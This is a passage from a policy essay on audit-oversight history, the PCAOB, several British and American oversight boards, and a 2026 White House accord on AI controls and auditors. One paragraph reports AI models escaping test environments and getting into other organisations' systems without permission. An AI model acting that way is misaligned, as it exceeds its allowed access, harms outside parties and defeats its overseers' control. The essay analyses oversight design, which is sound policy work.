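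Pitt replied the next day that the issues were "too important for the POB simply to walk away", according to IAS Plus' *US Public Oversight Board votes to cease operations* (2002). AccessWDUN reported that he urged the members to reconsider and promised the Board "direct involvement, not just oversight" in discipline and quality control. This is hard to reconcile with what Melancon had said by telephone. In *Remarks at the 29th Annual Securities Regulation Institute*, Pitt (2002) praised the members as able and public-spirited and hoped that many of them would help create and run the new body. Perhaps he wanted to work with the members but not to keep the POB, and neither he nor the AICPA had told them so in time.

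The Board kept to its decision to dissolve. It had planned to close by 31 March but stayed open until 1 May to finish its business. Its executive director and staff went on overseeing peer review for the SEC as a transition team, under an agreement with the Practice Section. The SEC also took over the unfinished independence reviews and in March announced a plan for completing them.

### Was Pitt's plan worse than the Board?

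Bowsher contended that Pitt's plan would increase the industry's influence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Chief Pushes Accounting Agenda* (2002). The plan's contents give that charge only modest support. Pitt called it regulation by the private sector but not by the profession, though CFO pointed out that this also described the Board. None of the Board's members was a practising auditor, while Pitt promised only that a substantial majority of members would come from outside the profession. The plan's real gain in independence was in funding, because Pitt wanted companies and stock markets to share the cost with the audit firms.

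Bowsher had better grounds for complaining about how Pitt had made the plan. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, criticised an industry for designing its own regulation in "negotiations with its former lawyer", meaning Pitt. The plan also left auditing standards entirely to the AICPA, whose standard-setting the Board had overseen for less than a year. Pitt said he would help Congress if it wanted a law, but he had not asked for one. Without a statute, the new body would have had trouble demanding evidence from anyone outside the audit firms.

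Pitt objected that the profession funded the Board. According to CFO, he contended that this compromised its objectivity even though its members were not accountants. Harold Williams, the former SEC chairman, told senators in February 2002 that it was "beholden" to those it was supposed to oversee. Some accountants had been harsher. CPA Trendlines' *CPAs Get a Reminder on How to Be an Auditor* (2000) claimed that the Board had "never done much of note" and suggested that it was only then ceasing to be a captive of the Big Five and the AICPA.

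The firms' defence, that for more than twenty years they had paid everything the Board asked for, supports this criticism. Either the profession was a generous sponsor, or the Board had never asked for money to do something that seriously threatened the largest firms. When it finally did, the Practice Section refused within five months. Even if the Board's members were fearless in private, they might have learned over the years which projects were likely to be welcome.

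On the other hand, the Board accepted Turner's request in twelve days and kept pressing the firms after they refused to pay. A board bought by the profession would not have done that or dissolved itself in protest. The dues probably limited what the Board could do more than they corrupted its judgement.

### The institute that the Board proposed

On 19 March 2002 the Board gave the Senate Banking Committee a white paper, *The Road to Reform*, which proposed a statutory regulator. This Independent Institute of Accountancy would bring standards, inspection and discipline together. As late as August 2000 the Board had thought Congress unlikely to create such a body.

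Others were reaching the same conclusion. In May the GAO wrote that the self-regulatory system was "broken", that the SEC had not overseen it effectively, and that a new body needed a basis in statute. Pitt published detailed rules for his own version in June, when Congress was already considering House and Senate bills. Investment Executive's *SEC proposes new board to oversee auditors* (2002) noted that all three proposals had a majority of members from outside the profession but differed on who should pay. Days later WorldCom, a telephone company, disclosed a huge accounting fraud. In July Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the PCAOB. The Board's resignation and white paper may have helped the act pass, but WorldCom probably mattered more.

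| | The old Board | The institute it proposed | The PCAOB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Five, part-time, whom the Board itself elected | Seven, two of them full-time; the heads of the SEC, Federal Reserve and Treasury would choose the chair and, with the chair, the rest | Five, full-time, whom the SEC appoints after consulting the Federal Reserve and Treasury |
| Funding | Dues from audit firms, with a ceiling | Fees on public companies, according to revenue | Fees mainly on public companies, according to market value |
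| Inspection | Watched firms review one another | Own staff every year for firms with more than 100 public clients; for the rest, reviewers whom the institute would choose and pay | Own staff every year for firms with more than 100 public clients, and at least every three years for other auditors of public companies |
| Evidence | Voluntary co-operation | Subpoenas, and protection for its files | Power to demand papers and testimony from audit firms; SEC subpoenas for anyone else; protected files |
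| Discipline | None of its own | Fines, suspension or expulsion from the profession, after public hearings | Fines, suspension or loss of registration, usually after closed hearings |
| SEC's role | Read its files | General oversight, but no power to remove members | Approves rules and budget, reviews sanctions and can remove members |

Congress adopted most of the Board's design. The act lets inspectors examine audits that are the subject of a lawsuit, removing the restriction that had kept Andersen's reviewers out of the Enron files. An audit firm that refuses to hand over evidence can lose its registration, and with it the right to audit public companies, so the PCAOB does not need to rely on firms' goodwill or on press reports of late documents.

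The white paper went further than Congress on some points. It would have brought the Financial Accounting Standards Board under the institute, whereas Congress left that body separate but gave it a secure income from fees on companies. The Board also wanted companies to change their audit firm every seven years, while Congress only made them change the partner in charge every five. The Board wanted inspection reports to be fully public, but Congress allowed quality control faults to be kept secret.

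The PCAOB differs most from the institute the Board proposed in how much control the SEC has over it. An SEC chairman had just planned the Board's future without involving it, so the Board proposed that only a two-thirds vote of the institute's own members could remove one of them. Congress instead let the SEC remove PCAOB members, but only for good cause. In 2010 the Supreme Court held in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* that this protected members too much, because the president could in turn remove SEC commissioners only for cause. The court struck out the restriction and let the PCAOB continue. The institute's removal rule would almost certainly have failed the same test, because its members would have answered only to one another.

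### The PCAOB in 2026

The PCAOB is a private non-profit corporation that oversees about 1,500 audit firms and charges fees to more than 8,400 public companies. In 2024 its inspectors visited 232 firms and examined 930 audits. These figures come from a PCAOB board member's critical article for the Cato Institute.

Bowsher was hampered because the firms could cut his budget. The article makes the opposite complaint about the PCAOB, that it can raise money from companies with no effective limit. Its budget grew by 40 per cent between 2022 and 2025, with the SEC's approval each year. The PCAOB cut its budget by 9 per cent for 2026, which still leaves it about 27 per cent above the 2022 level. Another complaint is that the chair also serves as chief executive and alone can call a meeting. A third concerns enforcement. About 27 per cent of enforcement orders between January 2022 and March 2025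 dealt with minor matters such as late forms, though these orders brought in only 6 per cent of the penalty money.

Opponents have tried to fold the PCAOB into the SEC. In May 2025 the House passed the transfer as part of a large tax and spending bill, but the Senate dropped it after its parliamentarian ruled that it did not belong in a budget bill. The Cato article proposes trying again, making the PCAOB an advisory body at first and abolishing it within three years. Inspectors would then work for an agency whose budget Congress approves, and the two organisations would no longer duplicate each other's work.

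In 2002, when some critics wanted the government to regulate auditors directly, Pitt made the best case against it. He expected the SEC to be slower, more procedural and less flexible than a private body under its supervision. Inspections would also have to compete with the SEC's other work for money that Congress sets each year, and few people push for audit inspection when no large company has recently collapsed.

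The Cato article argues that the SEC could move the PCAOB's enforcement programme into its own by making a rule, without a new law. Mondaq's *SEC Forms Beefed Up Enforcement Unit To Focus On Public Companies* (2026) explains that on 5 August 2026 the SEC set up a Financial Reporting and Accounting Unit, whose remit includes the quality and independence of audits. The SEC could always pursue bad auditors, and the unit has no new legal powers, but it gives the SEC a specialist team for cases that the PCAOB might otherwise bring.

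The PCAOB has been changing too. In June 2026 it proposed dropping a 2024 requirement that the largest auditors hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate within weeks (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). But it also took on a new board member that month, and each of the enforcement units it created in November has its own chief (Bramwell 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*), so it is not simply winding down.

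As of early December 2026, the PCAOB is still a separate body with its own inspectors and income. Audit firms cannot cut off its money or keep their files from it. The SEC, which chooses its members and approves its budget, could weaken it far more easily than the firms could.

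## How have similar boards fared elsewhere?

Congress gave auditors a regulator with legal powers, but boards that mainly watch and report still operate in other fields. Five have faced a serious test in recent years. Three are British and oversee the regulators of lawyers, health professionals and the press. The other two oversee American nuclear weapons sites and the social media company Meta. Some of the five have slightly more power than the Public Oversight Board had. The lawyers' board can give orders, the health board can do so if Parliament agrees, and Meta's board can overrule the company on individual posts. Comparing the five helps to show how much difference such powers make.

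### Lawyers in England and Wales

The Legal Services Board (LSB) oversees the bodies that regulate lawyers in England and Wales, including the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA). The *Legal Services Act 2007* requires the LSB to make rules that separate a professional body's role as a regulator from its role as its members' representative. The people who do the regulating must be able to speak freely to the LSB, including when they think the professional body is undermining them. The Public Oversight Board had no power to separate those two roles at the AICPA.

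The act allows the LSB to do the following to a regulator:

- set performance targets for it
- direct it to take specific steps, and ask the High Court to enforce the direction
- publish a statement censuring it, after at least 28 days' notice
- fine it for disobeying a direction or breaking certain rules, up to a maximum set with the consent of the Lord Chancellor, the justice minister
- take over some of its work, if the milder powers would not be enough.

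Before using its enforcement powers, the LSB must in most cases conclude that the regulator's conduct has harmed, or is likely to harm, aims such as protecting consumers. It cannot tell a regulator how to decide a particular disciplinary case. Within those limits the LSB has line authority, but it has rarely used it. Legal Futures' *SRA “should have done more” to prevent Axiom Ince, says LSB report* counts only two uses of the enforcement powers in 15 years. These were the 2018 censure of the Law Society, the solicitors' professional association, over its governance arrangements for the SRA, and the Axiom Ince case.

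The law firm Axiom Ince grew quickly through mergers and acquisitions. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) intervened on 3 October 2023, and the firm stopped trading that month with about £60 million of its clients' money missing. Roughly 1,400 people lost their jobs. The Legal Services Board's *LSB orders SRA actions after £60m client money loss at Axiom Ince* reports that the owner also held the posts responsible for legal practice, finance and money-laundering compliance. The SRA did not step in soon enough.

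The Legal Services Board (LSB) hired Carson McDowell, a Northern Irish law firm that the SRA does not regulate, to examine how the SRA had handled the Axiom Ince case. The review found that the SRA had not acted adequately, effectively or efficiently before it closed Axiom Ince, according to the LSB's *Enforcement action begun against SRA following Axiom Ince review*. The LSB announced enforcement in late October 2024, when the Law Society of Ireland published *SRA 'must change' after Axiom failings*. The LSB then had to consult the Lord Chancellor, the competition regulator, a consumer panel and the head of the judiciary.

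The LSB issued binding directions to the SRA on 29 May 2025, according to The Law Society's *Law Society response to LSB actions against the SRA following Axiom Ince* (2025). The SRA had twelve months to get better at spotting risks from mergers and company structures, strengthen its protection of clients' money, and tighten controls where one person owns a firm, manages it and oversees its compliance. It also had to report progress every three months. New Law Journal's *Regulator sanctioned for Axiom Ince failings* adds that the SRA had to hire independent auditors to evaluate its compliance with the directions.

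The LSB used its legal powers to get firm commitments, with deadlines and outside checks, from the SRA, which had refused to apologise the year before (Legal Futures, *LSB lays out actions for SRA to avoid another Axiom Ince*). But the directions came nearly 20 months after Axiom Ince closed, and they could not recover the clients' money. The LSB said it would also consider what the case meant for how it assesses regulators, which suggests that its routine assessments had not prompted the SRA to change in time.

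The effect of the directions themselves is harder to judge. The SRA had already drawn up what the LSB called a robust plan and begun to carry it out, perhaps because of the critical review or perhaps because it knew that directions were coming. If the publicity from the review was enough, the directions mainly made it harder for the SRA to abandon the plan later.

### Nurses, midwives and the other health professions

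The Professional Standards Authority (PSA) oversees ten regulators of health and care professions in Britain. Each year it must report to Parliament on how well they work. It measures each regulator against 18 standards, with an intensive review every three years and shorter checks in between. Its reviewers can audit case files, so they see some of the regulator's decisions as well as its policies.

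The PSA has one power to give orders, and it is hard to use. The *National Health Service Reform and Health Care Professions Act 2002* requires regulators to co-operate with the PSA and lets it direct most of them to make a rule that would protect the public. A direction takes effect only if ministers put an order before Parliament and both Houses approve it. Directions about Northern Ireland's pharmacists need the equivalent Northern Irish approval. The Act's official notes call this a reserve power and suggest using it to make all the regulators' disciplinary rules consistent. It was not designed for a regulator that has good rules but fails to follow them.

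The Nursing and Midwifery Council (NMC) became that kind of regulator. It had 867,265 nurses, midwives and other nursing professionals on its register at the end of 2025. In July 2024 an independent review raised serious concerns about its culture. The Professional Standards Authority's *Nursing and Midwifery Council Performance Review* (2026) gives the NMC's results over three reviews.

| Review | Standards met, out of 18 |
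|---|---|
| 2022/23 | 17 |
| 2023/24 | 11 |
| 2024/25 (calendar year 2025) | 9 |

Nursing in Practice's *Super-regulator finds ‘weaknesses’ across NMC’s regulatory functions* reported that only one regulator besides the NMC had ever missed as many as seven standards in a year. In response, the PSA dropped its three-year review cycle for the NMC, carried out two intensive reviews in a row and planned a third. It also wrote to the health secretary and the chair of the parliamentary health committee.

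Reviewers at the Professional Standards Authority (PSA) audited 42 of the riskier complaints that the Nursing and Midwifery Council (NMC) had closed at the first stage, and found that it had closed six of them, or one in seven, too early. The rate for ordinary complaints was probably lower, because the PSA had picked difficult ones. The reviewers also found that the NMC relied on universities' own accounts of their nursing courses without checking them. The PSA had warned about this the year before, and it said the danger had since become real at Southampton Solent University.

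The fall from 11 to 9 does not necessarily mean that the NMC got worse during 2025. The PSA looked harder than before and acknowledged that the NMC had become much quicker at deciding which complaints to investigate. Part of the fall came from an old failure discovered only in February 2026. The NMC's procedure required registration staff to pass high-risk or borderline applications, involving health problems or criminal convictions, to a more senior official, and for years they had not done so.

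A whistleblower on the NMC's staff raised the matter, according to Newswav's *Scandal hit nursing regulator still failing to address problems*. The NMC then rechecked 18,060 applications from a 12-year period and said that 15 people on its register should have been barred. Midway through that period, the PSA had passed the NMC on 17 of 18 standards. Much like the peer reviewers of audit firms, the PSA had seen a procedure that looked sound without opening the files that would have shown staff ignoring it.

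Publicity did get the NMC's attention. On the day of the 2025 review, it promised a turnaround in *NMC already improving following PSA Performance Review for 2023–2024* (2025). A year later, its *New NMC accelerates change and improvement* (2026) stressed the PSA's praise for its new leaders. But the NMC had appointed an interim chief executive in January 2025 and a new chair that April, before the PSA published its score of 11 in June. The 2024 culture review is a more likely cause of these leadership changes than the PSA's reports.

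### Newspapers that stayed outside

The Press Recognition Panel (PRP) has less power than any of the others. A royal charter created it in 2014, after the Leveson Inquiry into misconduct by the British press. The PRP decides whether press regulators that apply to it meet the charter's criteria, and grants or withholds recognition. It does not regulate newspapers itself, and no regulator has to apply.

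Only one press regulator, Impress, has won recognition. Most of the large newspapers belong to the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which "has not and does not intend to seek recognition", according to its *News & analysis*. Some years ago, Legal Futures' *Press panel pleads with government to introduce legal costs incentive* counted 193 titles in Impress, none of them a major publication, and more than 2,600 in IPSO. Several thousand news publishers belonged to neither.

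The large publishers objected to any regulator that depended on a charter granted by the state, which they saw as a threat to press freedom. Their trade association challenged the recognition of Impress, lost in the High Court in October 2017 and abandoned its appeal in January 2019, according to an encyclopedia article on *Bywire News*.

Parliament had tried to give newspapers a reason to join a recognised regulator. Under section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013, a publisher that stayed out could have had to pay the legal costs of someone who sued it, even if the publisher won. In evidence published by the UK Parliament during the debates on repeal, the PRP described this as the incentive that underpinned the whole system. But ministers never brought section 40 into force, so E, the loss from exclusion in the model of compliance set out earlier, was close to zero. Joining, meanwhile,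 would have meant accepting a regulator the newspapers disliked.

Parliament repealed section 40 in 2024. According to the Press Recognition Panel's *Annual Recognition Report* (2025), the government rushed the repeal through just before the general election with the support of Labour, which was then in opposition and had reversed its position. Labour is now in government and has said it has no plans to bring section 40 back, according to Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025).

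The repeal did not change any newspaper's legal bills, because the rule had never applied. But it ended the possibility that the rule would one day apply, which was the PRP's only hope of a legal backstop. In its *Annual Report 2024*, IPSO welcomed the end of "an important legal uncertainty" and announced a new five-year funding agreement with its publishers. The threat of the rule may once have given publishers a reason to keep IPSO respectable, but in eleven years it did not bring any large newspaper into the recognised system.

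In its first annual report, the PRP said the system would have succeeded when all or most publishers belonged to a recognised regulator, according to Inforrm's *Press Recognition Panel Report* (2016). By that test, the system has plainly failed. The PRP still publishes an annual report and lays it before Parliament. It also reviews IPSO without being asked, using IPSO's published complaints data, rulings and annual reports. In May 2026 it concluded that IPSO did not protect the public effectively and behaved like a trade body (Press Recognition Panel, *PRP publishes updated review of IPSO’s complaints process*, 2026).

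The PRP's importance depends on publishers leaving IPSO for a recognised regulator, so its criticism is not neutral. It also has an unusual difficulty with publicity, because it needs newspapers to print stories that embarrass the press.

### Nuclear weapons sites in the United States

The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns the sites where contractors make, maintain and dismantle nuclear weapons. It is not a profession, but it sets and enforces its own safety rules there, much as auditors used to police themselves. According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), accidents at civilian reactors, including Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, led politicians to doubt that DOE could manage the danger without outside scrutiny. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in 1988.

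By law the DNFSB has five members, all experts in nuclear safety, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. It has about 110 staff and keeps inspectors at five of DOE's ten active sites. It cannot write rules or impose penalties. It publishes recommendations, which the energy secretary must answer in writing but may reject. The secretary must also give the DNFSB "prompt and unfettered access" to the places, people and information it considers necessary, a legal right the Public Oversight Board did not have.

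In January 2024 the DNFSB urged DOE to improve safety when trucks move radioactive material around the Los Alamos laboratory, because the site had not analysed accidents such as a crash off a steep cliff. When DOE rejected an earlier recommendation about the tritium facilities at the Savannah River site, the board told it to report every year on safety improvements there instead. DOE missed the April 2026 deadline for one of these reports.

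#### The 2018 dispute over access

In May 2018 DOE issued Order 140.1, which gave new instructions for dealing with the DNFSB. The order sharply limited the DNFSB's access to contractors, according to Defense Daily's *Federal Safety Board Details Fears of Lost Access at Nuclear Weapons Sites*. At a public hearing the DNFSB held that August, its staff testified that they had struggled since May to get information about a worker's complaint at Los Alamos and about safety problems at the plutonium facility there (Insurance Journal, 2018). DOE officials denied that they were changing their approach to safety.

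Congress sided with the DNFSB. In an April 2026 letter, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) explains that lawmakers amended its founding law in the defence act for 2020. They limited the secretary's power to refuse the board's staff access, and they confirmed that the board may see drafts and internal deliberations as long as it does not publish them. The GAO later found that Order 140.1 had wrongly let DOE decide what the DNFSB needed to see. DOE revised the order, and the two bodies signed an agreement on access in February 2022. The board's legal powers did help resolve the dispute, but it took almost four years.

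Two outside assessments in 2018 blamed low morale and weaker work at the DNFSB on divisions and dysfunction among its members. The 2020 act therefore sought to ensure turnover by barring members from staying on after their terms ended, except to preserve a quorum. But presidents and the Senate did not fill seats as fast as members left, and the DNFSB has not had five members since 2017.

#### One member left

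Joyce Connery, then the chair, left in January 2025, which reduced the DNFSB to two members, one short of a quorum (DNFSB Office of the Inspector General, 2025). Thomas Summers finished his second term on 18 October 2025, leaving only Patricia Lee, whose term ends in October 2027 (Nuclear News, *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum*, 2025). The staff kept working, and *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) described a continuing review of the Los Alamos plutonium facility. But DNFSB officials told the GAO that after a year without a quorum, the board could no longer hold hearings or issue the formal recommendations that the secretary must answer.

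Access shrank over the same months. On 1 July 2025, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025) told Congress that DOE had not refused any requests in the previous six months. In January 2026, the board (2026) again reported no formal refusals but complained of delays. By July 2026, the board (2026) had listed eight outright refusals in six months and called its difficulties with access the most significant in its history.

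Several of the refusals stemmed from a DOE memorandum of 10 March 2026, in which the department told site managers to withhold information if they believed a request fell outside the DNFSB's authority, and to refer the question to headquarters. DOE also barred them from sharing draft safety rules. It argued that the DNFSB was an advisory agency, that many buildings on DOE sites were neither nuclear nor for defence, and that it had to protect the president's and the secretary's private deliberations. The DNFSB answered that Congress had settled the point about drafts in 2020. On nuclear weapons, it pointed out that DOE had cited the part of the law that keeps weapon safety outside the DNFSB's functions but had left out the next sentence, which gives the DNFSB access to any weapons information it needs for its work. The DNFSB has the stronger argument on both points because the law's wording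 is explicit.

After the refusals, DOE staff paused their help with a review of electrical testers at the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons, and the DNFSB could not complete it. Operators rely on these testers to protect nuclear explosives from stray electricity. Losing access also meant that the board published less. It stopped posting its inspectors' weekly reports while it worked with DOE to check documents for sensitive material, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. On 23 November 2026, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported that the board still could not get full access to the Nevada site.

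Some DOE officials said they had not answered certain requests because the DNFSB lacked a quorum. The DNFSB replied that the duty to co-operate does not depend on a quorum. Vacancies cannot be the whole explanation, because DOE also restricted access in 2018, when the DNFSB had four members. But vacancies do make it harder for the board to contest such restrictions. In 2018 it questioned DOE officials at a public hearing, which it cannot hold with only one member.

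### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up the Oversight Board to review its decisions about what users may post. The board began work in 2020 with academics, journalists and civil society figures among its members. Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* explains that the board's rulings on whether Meta was right to remove or keep a particular post bind the company, but that Meta may decline the policy changes the board recommends.

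Meta's board oversees one company directly, rather than a profession through a self-regulatory body. It has no members to exclude and cannot compare one firm's practice with another's. No law requires Meta to keep it.

*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), a July 2026 article that urges AI companies to adopt similar bodies, reports that Meta's Oversight Board has issued more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the board's count, Meta has adopted about 75 per cent of the recommendations in whole or in part. Yoshino and Lemos both sit on the board, so they have an interest in its reputation, though they also call it far from perfect. Meta's count of recommendations is similar; Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, reports that the company had responded to 326 by December 2025.

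A company can respond to a recommendation without changing anything, and adopting part of one may mean very little. An appendix from Meta shows the progress of 89 recommendations in the second half of 2025, presumably excluding most of those Meta had closed earlier.

| Type | Complete | In progress | Long term | No further updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Policy | 6 | 34 | 3 | 0 |
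| Enforcement | 7 | 13 | 9 | 1 |
| Total | 21 | 49 | 17 | 2 |

Meta had completed about a quarter of the 89 recommendations, including half of those on transparency, which mostly ask a company to publish more, but only 6 of the 43 on policy. The difference might reflect how hard the work is as much as how willing Meta was. Some of the changes were substantive. For example, the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes how Meta ended what was in effect a blanket ban on the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as martyr, when users applied it to people on the company's list of dangerous individuals.

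The board faced a test in January 2025, when Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a broad relaxation of the company's rules. Among other changes, Meta dropped its restrictions on calling gay people mentally ill and stopped scanning its platforms for what it called less severe violations. Zuckerberg blamed the old system for "too many mistakes and too much censorship", without giving error rates. In April the board criticised the overhaul and made 17 recommendations, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). It could overrule Meta on the posts it reviewed, but it could not suspend the new rules. In December 2025, reviewing its first five years, the board admitted to frustrations.

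The Public Oversight Board resigned when Pitt planned its future without it, whereas Meta's board stayed and went on issuing decisions.

### Which features go with results?

All five boards publish their findings, but they differ in nearly everything else.

| | LSB (lawyers) | PSA (health) | PRP (press) | DNFSB (weapons sites) | Oversight Board (Meta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Regulators' staff may speak to it freely; it can commission outside reviews | Regulators must co-operate; it audits files | Only published material, for regulators that do not apply | A strong legal right, which DOE resisted in 2018 and 2026 | Appealed cases; it checks Meta's progress from published information |
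| Publicity | Published reviews; formal censure | Yearly report to Parliament; letters to ministers | Yearly report to Parliament; reviews of IPSO | Public recommendations; routine site reports until 2026 | Published decisions and reports |
| Exclusion | Withdrawal of a regulator's authorisation, never used | None | Withholding recognition, which costs publishers almost nothing | None | None |
| Funding | Compulsory levy on regulators | Compulsory fees from regulators | Government grant | Congress | A trust that Meta pays into |
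| Legal backstop | Its own directions, with the High Court behind them | Parliament can approve directions on rules | None since 2024 | Congress can change the law | None |
| Result of the test | Binding orders about 20 months after the collapse | Closer scrutiny; the score fell from 17 to 9 | No large newspaper joined | Congress restored access after 2018; DOE cut it again in 2026 | Meta changed its rules first and received criticism later |

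The clearest results came when somebody with legal power acted on what the board had found. The LSB issued its own directions, and Congress rewrote the DNFSB's law. Nobody with such power has acted on the PRP's reports, and they have changed little. Legal powers also have to be in force and enforced. Section 40 was on the statute book for eleven years without taking effect, and as late as November 2026 nobody had made DOE respect the DNFSB's legal right of access.

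Secure funding does not distinguish the successful boards from the failures. The bodies that these five boards oversee cannot refuse to pay them, as the Practice Section refused to pay the Public Oversight Board in 2000, yet the boards' results vary widely. Funding may still be necessary, because a board without money cannot investigate. Governments can also weaken a board by leaving its seats empty, as happened with the DNFSB.

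The power to exclude members or regulators added almost nothing to these boards' influence. The Legal Services Board could seek to remove the Solicitors Regulation Authority's authorisation, but solicitors in England and Wales would then need a new regulator. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants faced much the same problem with the largest audit firms. The Press Recognition Panel can withhold recognition freely because losing it would hurt nobody.

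Some evidence counts against the importance of a legal backstop. Meta's board has none, yet it gets individual posts restored and some policies changed. But a company may find it easy to keep a promise about single posts, and Meta chooses which recommendations to adopt. Its record suggests that a board without legal support can get many small changes, but is weak evidence that such a board could stop a large one. The SRA's case is also ambiguous, since the SRA began its reforms before the LSB issued any order.

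The DNFSB is the strongest evidence that a good statute is not enough. Its right of access is stronger than any the Public Oversight Board had, yet it lost access to safety meetings and to reports it had received for years. Access has limits even when a regulator co-operates. The PSA could audit the NMC's files and reported on the NMC to Parliament every year, but it learned of the registration failure only after an NMC employee spoke up.

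## What is there for an oversight board to oversee in AI today?

The legal, health and press boards exist to watch other regulators. A board for AI would have none to watch, because as of early December 2026 the developers of frontier models had no self-regulatory body. They had a short accord with the White House and an industry group that publishes guidance, and three of them were planning a standards authority. Several states had also passed AI safety laws.

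### The accord of September 2026

President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip company Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to use the term.

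Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic disclosed four recent cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed that models had gone beyond the limits of their tests.

Under the accord, a company that trains or deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially over cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and hacking that nobody asked for
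- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the company's board of directors, which receives reports from the internal team and the auditor and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Public companies check their accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee. All four layers operate within a single company, and the company hires the outside auditor. Mautz would have called most of this private regulation. The accord has only one sentence about joint action by the companies, a promise to "meet regularly to establish standards" and best practices.

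The accord is not legally binding. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, it has no penalties, no federal agency to supervise compliance and no government certification. It also doesn't specify who the auditors will be or what they must test. The signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

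*Incumbent Advantage*, an AI Central newsletter article hostile to the accord, argues that every frontier developer already had safety teams, outside evaluations and some oversight by its directors. If so, the accord changed little on the day it was signed. The companies had also been asking for more safeguards. Earlier that month Amodei had called for slower development and for outside evaluators inside the laboratories. But a company that has publicly promised to hire an auditor will find it harder to back out when an audit becomes inconvenient.

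Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* names Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chip company AMD, and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos among those who attended the White House meeting but did not sign. The missing signatures may matter most for companies that offer other developers' models to their customers. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) points out that the accord purports to be made on behalf of everyone "training and deploying" frontier models, and far more companies deploy such models than train them.

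### What has come of it so far

On 4 October Trump announced a group of officials called the Super Intelligence Force. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former SEC chair. One of the vice-chairs is Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force has no statutory authority. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* adds that nothing released by the time of its launch gave it a role in enforcing the accord.

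The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for its work (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk in three areas, including "model control and accountability".

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the force met the six signatories, with SpaceX now listed in place of Musk's xAI, and they agreed on the following ones (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

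These dates make the accord easier to check, since whether a company has an auditor on January 1 is a yes-or-no question. But the accord sets no date for completing an audit, and the list includes no promise to publish the findings. The minimum standards are also internal to each company, so six companies could meet the January deadline with six different sets of rules.

#### Who would the auditors be?

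Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, thinks this is the accord's main gap. She complains in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that the signatories did not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her example is a firm that agrees to a narrow scope, tests the controls and issues a favourable report, even though it helped design those controls or left out the biggest risks. Schellman sells AI assessments and would benefit from a rule that favoured accredited firms like itself. But her point about scope is still strong, as Deloitte's clean report on Andersen showed.

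Others think companies should be free to choose their own auditors. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary that broadly welcomes the accord, argues that companies can pick a specialist auditor without waiting for the government to license one, and that rules written by officials would soon be out of date. That is an advantage while testing methods are changing so quickly. But under peer review, audit firms often changed reviewers after a bad report, and a developer could drop a critical auditor just as easily.

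Two efforts outside the accord could help settle who is qualified. Crowell & Moring report that California passed laws in October 2026 to create a process for validating AI auditors. Desai describes a joint service from the AICPA and a company called AIUC that combines SOC 2, an established examination of a firm's controls, with technical tests of AI agents that assessors repeat every quarter. Neither effort makes anyone responsible for comparing frontier developers with one another.

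According to the Hindustan Times, Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, which would be closer to an oversight board, but he did not name any members or explain how it would work.

### Could anyone enforce the accord?

According to the Cato commentary, the FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company that broke its public promises might face a federal case. This could give the accord some legal force without a new law.

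The route looks narrow. According to AI Central, the accord uses the word "should" throughout, which makes a breach difficult to prove. The December deadlines are firmer, but the White House published them, and the FTC would have a stronger case against a company that had made the same claim to its own customers. An agency that relied on this power would also punish companies for what they had said about their safety work, regardless of how good that work was, so a developer could reduce its legal risk by promising less.

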